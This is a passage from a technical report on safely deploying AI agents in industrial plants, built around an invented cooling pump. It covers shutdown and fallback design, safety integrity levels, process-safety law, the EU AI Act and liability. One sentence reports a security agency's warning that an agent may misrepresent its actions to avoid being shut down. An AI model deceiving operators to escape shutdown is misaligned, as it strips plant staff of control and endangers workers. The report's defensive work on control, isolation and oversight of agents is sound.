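A drift warning may leave engineers time to investigate, but some events need an immediate response. For P-201's agent, the rules might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Automatic response |
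|---|---|
| Readings are more than 10 minutes old | Block new actions on the pump |
| The existing model is outside its training range | Restrict the agent to informing |
| The pump's measured speed doesn't match the command | Return the pump to conventional control and alert the operator |
| The gate refuses three requests in a row for the same reason | End the task and call a person |
| The agent tries to reach a system outside its list | Revoke its credentials and alert the security team |

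The plant has to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, so the plant should revoke the agent's credentials and close its connections instead of telling it to stop. In case the agent goes offline, a program inside the OT network can switch back to conventional control when no valid message arrives within a set time.

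Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily make the equipment safe. If the agent has slowed P-201 by 10%, the pump could stay at that speed or return to its old one. Engineers should decide which in advance for each setpoint, since a sudden return could disturb every machine that uses the cooling water.

A stop should also affect as little of the plant as possible. NCSC recommends a tested isolation plan and describes ways to cut off one service or a whole site. If the agent and the historian have separate connections, the plant can disconnect the agent while the historian keeps sending data out. A data diode can keep that data flowing safely even while the rest of the site is isolated.

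### Fallback that staff have practised

Fallback is a planned return to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA recommends expanding the plant's existing safety and incident procedures to include the AI system's possible failures and ways to bypass or replace it. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices from US agencies for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

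Many organisations may not be ready to work manually for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure reflects respondents' own estimates and covers manual operation in general. Losing only an agent should be much less serious if the controllers and operators' screens still work.

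The main difficulty in working without the agent may be the amount of work. In the earlier invented example, staff spent 25 minutes on an alert with an agent, 35 with fixed rules and 90 with neither. At 20 alerts a day, that is about 8, 12 and 30 hours of staff time. A plant that had reduced its staff to cover only the 8 hours would fall about 22 hours further behind each day if they had to handle every alert by hand. Keeping the fixed rules as a fallback would reduce the daily shortfall to about 3 hours. The plant could also decide in advance which alerts can wait.

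Staff can practise working without the agent by switching it off for a shift, at short notice, while the plant is stable. The exercise should test whether planners can find the repair history, check the spare parts and release a work order in time. It should also test the return to normal, including who decides that the agent can restart and how staff update it on work done while it was off. If a crew replaced P-201's bearing during the exercise and recorded it only on paper, the agent might schedule the same job again.

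Staff should practise responding to a complete outage and also to an agent that keeps running but uses old readings or another pump's data. The second failure is harder to notice, and staff have to recognise it before they can start the fallback. They should practise this in a simulator, where a missed error can't damage the pump.

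## Safety standards, law and responsibility

If an agent makes a dangerous change and staff don't start the fallback in time, the plant depends on its protective functions, such as a trip that stops a compressor before it overheats. Safety standards specify how reliable each function must be. The law determines who must keep the plant safe and who pays after an accident.

### Safety integrity levels

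Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for it, and IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries, chemical plants and other process industries. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without a protective function, $f_0$, and how often the company can tolerate it, $f_t$. The function has to reduce the risk by a factor of:

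$$R = \frac{f_0}{f_t}$$

The IEC, which publishes both standards, gives the example of an accident that would kill someone about once every 10 years (IEC, 2022). A protective function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lowers the frequency to about once every 800 years but doesn't make the accident less severe.

For a function that seldom has to act, $R$ is one divided by the probability that it fails when needed. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs):

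| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-9}$ |

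Engineers use the last column for functions that have to act more than once a year, according to HSE.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor to the valve. In another of IEC's examples, the function must open a valve within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and it must reduce risk by a factor of 150 (SIL 2). A vendor's claim that its agent "is SIL 2" would mean little unless the vendor named the function and the equipment around it.

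### How much protection a control system can provide

IEC 61511 lets a company count its basic process control system as protection that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, but no more. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who sits on the US committee for these standards, illustrates this with a heater that burns gas to warm a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. In many plants, the control system then turns the flame down to its minimum, and a separate safety system cuts off the gas if the flow doesn't recover.

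Turning down the flame can count as reducing the risk by a factor of 10 if the company designs it for this hazard, documents and tests it, protects it from tampering and controls changes to it. But if a fault in the same control loop stopped the flow, the company probably shouldn't count this safeguard. Marszal also explains that at most two items in one accident scenario, including the fault that starts it, may depend on the control system.

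These rules limit how much credit a company can give the checks around an agent. Suppose P-201's agent sends a bad speed setpoint through the control system. That fault is one of the two items, so the company could count either a validation gate or an alarm in the same control system, but not both. Even if the gate blocked 99% of harmful proposals in tests, the company could assume only 90% unless engineers built the gate to the standard for safety systems.

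Human approval has a similar limit. HSE accepts that an ordinary alarm system can reduce risk by a factor of 10 at most. If a company claims more, the alarm and the operator who responds to it count as a safety-related system and need their own SIL. The same reasoning would apply to a planner who approves an agent's proposals, and the experiments on human review give little reason to claim more than a factor of 10.

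### Why an agent is hard to certify

The IEC distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. A relay wears out at random, and engineers can use records of many identical relays to estimate how often they fail. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specifications, software, maintenance or later changes. They can affect every copy of a product under the same conditions, so an identical spare doesn't protect against them.

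An agent's mistakes are mostly systematic. If it confuses equipment tags P-201 and P-210, a second copy may make the same mistake. Engineers normally prevent systematic failures by specifying the correct behaviour in advance and checking each stage of development against that specification. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, in which the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases and in changes made after the system entered service in another 20%.

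Nobody can write a complete specification of how a language model should respond to every manual, repair note and sensor reading. Its answers may vary, and the supplier may replace the model within months. The fastest agent in *OperAItor* also took 8 seconds on average to decide, which is too slow for a valve that must open in 2 seconds.

Testing alone can't show that a function meets SIL 2. By the $3/n$ rule, it would take at least 300 independent trials without a failure, and the standard also requires evidence of how the developers specified, built and changed the software. A company that buys access to a commercial language model can rarely obtain that evidence.

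CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and it says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. An agent that only gives advice may still have to meet such standards. IEC's list of systems that can fall under IEC 61508 includes decision-support tools whose errors affect safety, so an agent that advises operators on whether a vessel is safe to open could need the same evidence as an automatic interlock.

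### Risks from an agent outside the protective function

The usual design keeps the agent in the control or advisory layer and leaves protection to a conventional safety system. This is much safer, but the agent can still make accidents more frequent. If $d$ is the number of demands per year (occasions when the protective function has to act) and $p$ the probability that it fails, the accident rate is roughly:

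$$h = d \times p$$

Suppose the trip on the compressor cooled by P-201 fails once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2. The numbers are invented:

| | Demands on the trip | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | One every 10 years | One every 2,000 years |
| With an agent that adds one demand every 2 years | Six every 10 years | One every 333 years |

The trip is as reliable as before and still meets SIL 2, but accidents are six times as frequent. To return to the original risk, the trip would have to fail no more than once in 1,200 demands, which falls within SIL 3. If the agent caused more than one demand a year, engineers would have to assess the trip by its hourly failure rate instead.

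HSE warns about this effect for ordinary control systems. It doesn't let a company claim that a control system outside the safety standards fails less often than $10^{-5}$ times an hour, or about once every 11 years. A company would need good evidence to claim even that rate for an agent that can change setpoints.

An agent can also lead staff to switch off the protection. CISA names bypassed safety processes among the main risks of AI in OT. If P-201's agent wrongly concludes that the compressor's temperature sensor is faulty, a technician may bypass the trip while checking it. With the trip bypassed for a share $b$ of the time, its effective probability of failure is:

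$$p_{\text{eff}} = b + (1-b)\,p$$

Bypassing the trip for four days a year raises its probability of failure on demand from 0.005 to about 0.016, which puts it in the SIL 1 range. The risk is probably higher still, because the plant may be in trouble on the days when someone suspects a fault. A plant could reduce the risk by keeping bypass commands off the agent's list of tools and requiring independent evidence before anyone acts on an agent's claim that a safety sensor has failed.

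### ISO and IEC guidance on AI

ISO and IEC have begun to extend functional safety to AI. Their technical report TR 5469, published as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses:

- AI that performs a safety function
- conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI
- AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions

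A conventional trip that protects a compressor from an agent's setpoints belongs to the middle group. An agent that drafts the trip's logic for an engineer to check belongs to the last group, even if it never connects to the plant.

The report gives guidance and has no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains. ISO and IEC are developing a follow-up series, TS 22440. They registered Part 1, which covers requirements, as a project in May 2024, and closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which covers application examples, in April 2026. According to the UK standards body BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and gives specific details on machine learning. It's unclear how much the series will help with language models, which are hard to specify for the reasons above.

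### Process-safety law in Britain and the United States

Although a standard isn't automatically law, HSE's *Guidance for retrospective application* explains that inspectors in Britain use IEC 61511 as a benchmark of good practice when they judge whether a process site complies with its legal duties. Those duties include assessing risks, controlling them and keeping instrumented systems in good repair. They also cover functions below SIL 1, which HSE calls "low integrity" functions, so a company still has to assess an agent that it keeps outside the safety system.

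In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a process safety management standard since 1992 for sites with large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. Under its "management of change" requirements, an employer must consider several things before changing the technology, equipment or operating procedures of a covered process: the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train affected workers before the change takes effect.

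The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. A new bearing of the same type for P-201 would qualify. Giving an agent write access to P-201's speed almost certainly wouldn't, because it changes how the pump is controlled. It's less clear whether a new version of the agent's language model would qualify. The model's behaviour has no precise specification, so it's hard to argue that the new version meets the old specification, though the vendor may describe it as a routine update. It's safer to treat the new version as a change.

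A plant can review a permitted range of setpoints once, including the combinations of settings the agent could reach, instead of reviewing each setpoint the agent chooses. Anything outside that range would require a new review. CISA recommends that the plant's existing change process also cover suggestions from advisory AI systems. This makes sense when an agent proposes a new maintenance schedule, but it would be excessive for a single work order.

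Some sectors have their own rules. US nuclear operators must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before making a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety. On the North American electricity grid, a mandatory security standard requires companies to authorise and document changes to software on the more important control systems. Regulators wrote both rules for conventional systems, so a company that adds an agent has to show how they apply.

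### When the EU AI Act covers an industrial agent

The EU's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists these as including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't list chemical plants and factories as such, but an AI system there can still be high-risk if it's a safety component of a regulated product that needs an independent assessment.

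The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. It now covers a component with either of two properties:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

According to the introduction to the Omnibus, software meant only for automation, user assistance or better performance has no safety function. The definition would therefore usually exclude an agent that drafts work orders for a waterworks, but it would cover one that detects dangerous pressure in a gas network and closes a valve.

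An agent that adjusts a waterworks' pumps to save energy is harder to classify, because its purpose isn't safety but a bad setpoint could burst a main or contaminate the supply. The vendor could point out that Annex III covers only systems *intended* as safety components. A regulator could reply that the definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure is dangerous, and that the introduction to an EU law can't override its articles. The question is unsettled, so a utility shouldn't rely only on the vendor's description of the product.

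Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't specify how many errors they have to catch, so a plant could add an "approve" button and a stop control without knowing whether its reviewers notice bad proposals.

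The Omnibus postponed these requirements, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026:

| High-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing an agent's language model might count as a significant change. The Omnibus also gives bodies that assess AI products a list of technology codes, which includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies not covered elsewhere.

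### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the Omnibus doesn't change that date. Pumps, compressors and packaging machines can count as machinery. The Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. An ordinary pump doesn't need that assessment just because an external agent reads its vibration data.

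The European Union also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes this as excluding machinery from the Act's technical obligations. The European Commission now has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including human oversight, logs, quality management and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation could apply without them for about 18 months.

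Manufacturers still have to assess AI risks during that time. Before the final text was available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised them to use current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act until equivalent ones exist for machinery.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a plant owner who makes a substantial modification to a machine also takes on the manufacturer's duties. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Connecting an agent that only reads pump P-201's data shouldn't qualify, but letting the agent run the pump at speeds the manufacturer never intended might, if the pump then needed a new guard or trip.

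### Who is responsible for an approved recommendation

Suppose P-201's agent recommends replacing the bearing on day 18, and the planner approves. The bearing fails on day 16, cooling is lost, and the compressor's trip fails too. The accident destroys the compressor and burns a technician. The older model had given a range of 13 to 29 days, but the integrator's wrapper left it out.

| Party | Possible argument against it | Possible reply |
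|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | It gave the planner four minutes per proposal and never tested the wrapper | It followed the vendor's instructions and recognised standards |
| Planner or operator | They approved a risky date without checking the original prediction | The draft didn't show the range |
| Integrator | Its wrapper removed essential information | The owner accepted the design after testing |
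| Agent vendor | The agent chose a date without asking about uncertainty | It sold the agent for advice, with human review |
| Supplier of the older model | Its prediction was too optimistic | The bearing failed within the predicted range |

The plant owner keeps its statutory safety duties even if an AI agent made the recommendation or a contract blames the vendor. In Britain and the United States, an employer is also generally liable when an employee's negligence at work injures someone else. An injured US employee usually receives workers' compensation instead of suing the employer for negligence, but may still be able to sue an outside company such as the integrator.

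Contracts mostly decide which company pays for damaged equipment, such as a compressor. A software vendor may limit its liability to the fees it received, which could be far less than the cost of a long shutdown. This limit applies between the companies that signed the contract, so it generally doesn't restrict claims by an injured technician.

New EU product-liability rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product. An injured technician could claim against a manufacturer for a defect, including one in software, without proving negligence. The rules exclude property used only for professional purposes, so a plant's owner can't use them to recover the cost of a damaged compressor. In the United States, courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

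The effect of the planner's approval is also open to argument, but it should shift responsibility to the planner only to the extent that the planner had a real chance to find the error. The vendor could say that the planner made the final decision, so the agent didn't cause the accident. The stronger argument is that the vendor and integrator knew planners would rely on the draft, and that nobody could fairly expect a planner to notice a missing range in four minutes. The vendor's case would be much better if the screen had shown the range in red and the planner had ignored it.

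It's also unclear when an agent is legally defective. Every language model makes some mistakes, so one bad recommendation may not prove a defect. A claimant would have a better case if the vendor knew that its agent often ignored uncertainty, or could have prevented the error with a simple check. The integrator's mistake is easier to judge, because an engineer can compare the wrapper's input with its output.

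Clear contracts could prevent some of these disputes. For P-201, they could make the integrator responsible for passing on the prediction's range, the agent vendor for giving notice of model changes, and the owner for review time and testing. The AI Act already requires written agreements for high-risk systems, in which component suppliers promise to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule.

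These agreements can be applied after an accident only if the plant's log also includes the older model's original output, the wrapper's sentence and the screen the planner saw. If the log stored only the approved work order, nobody could tell whether the older model left out the range or the wrapper dropped it, and the older model's supplier might have to defend a correct prediction.
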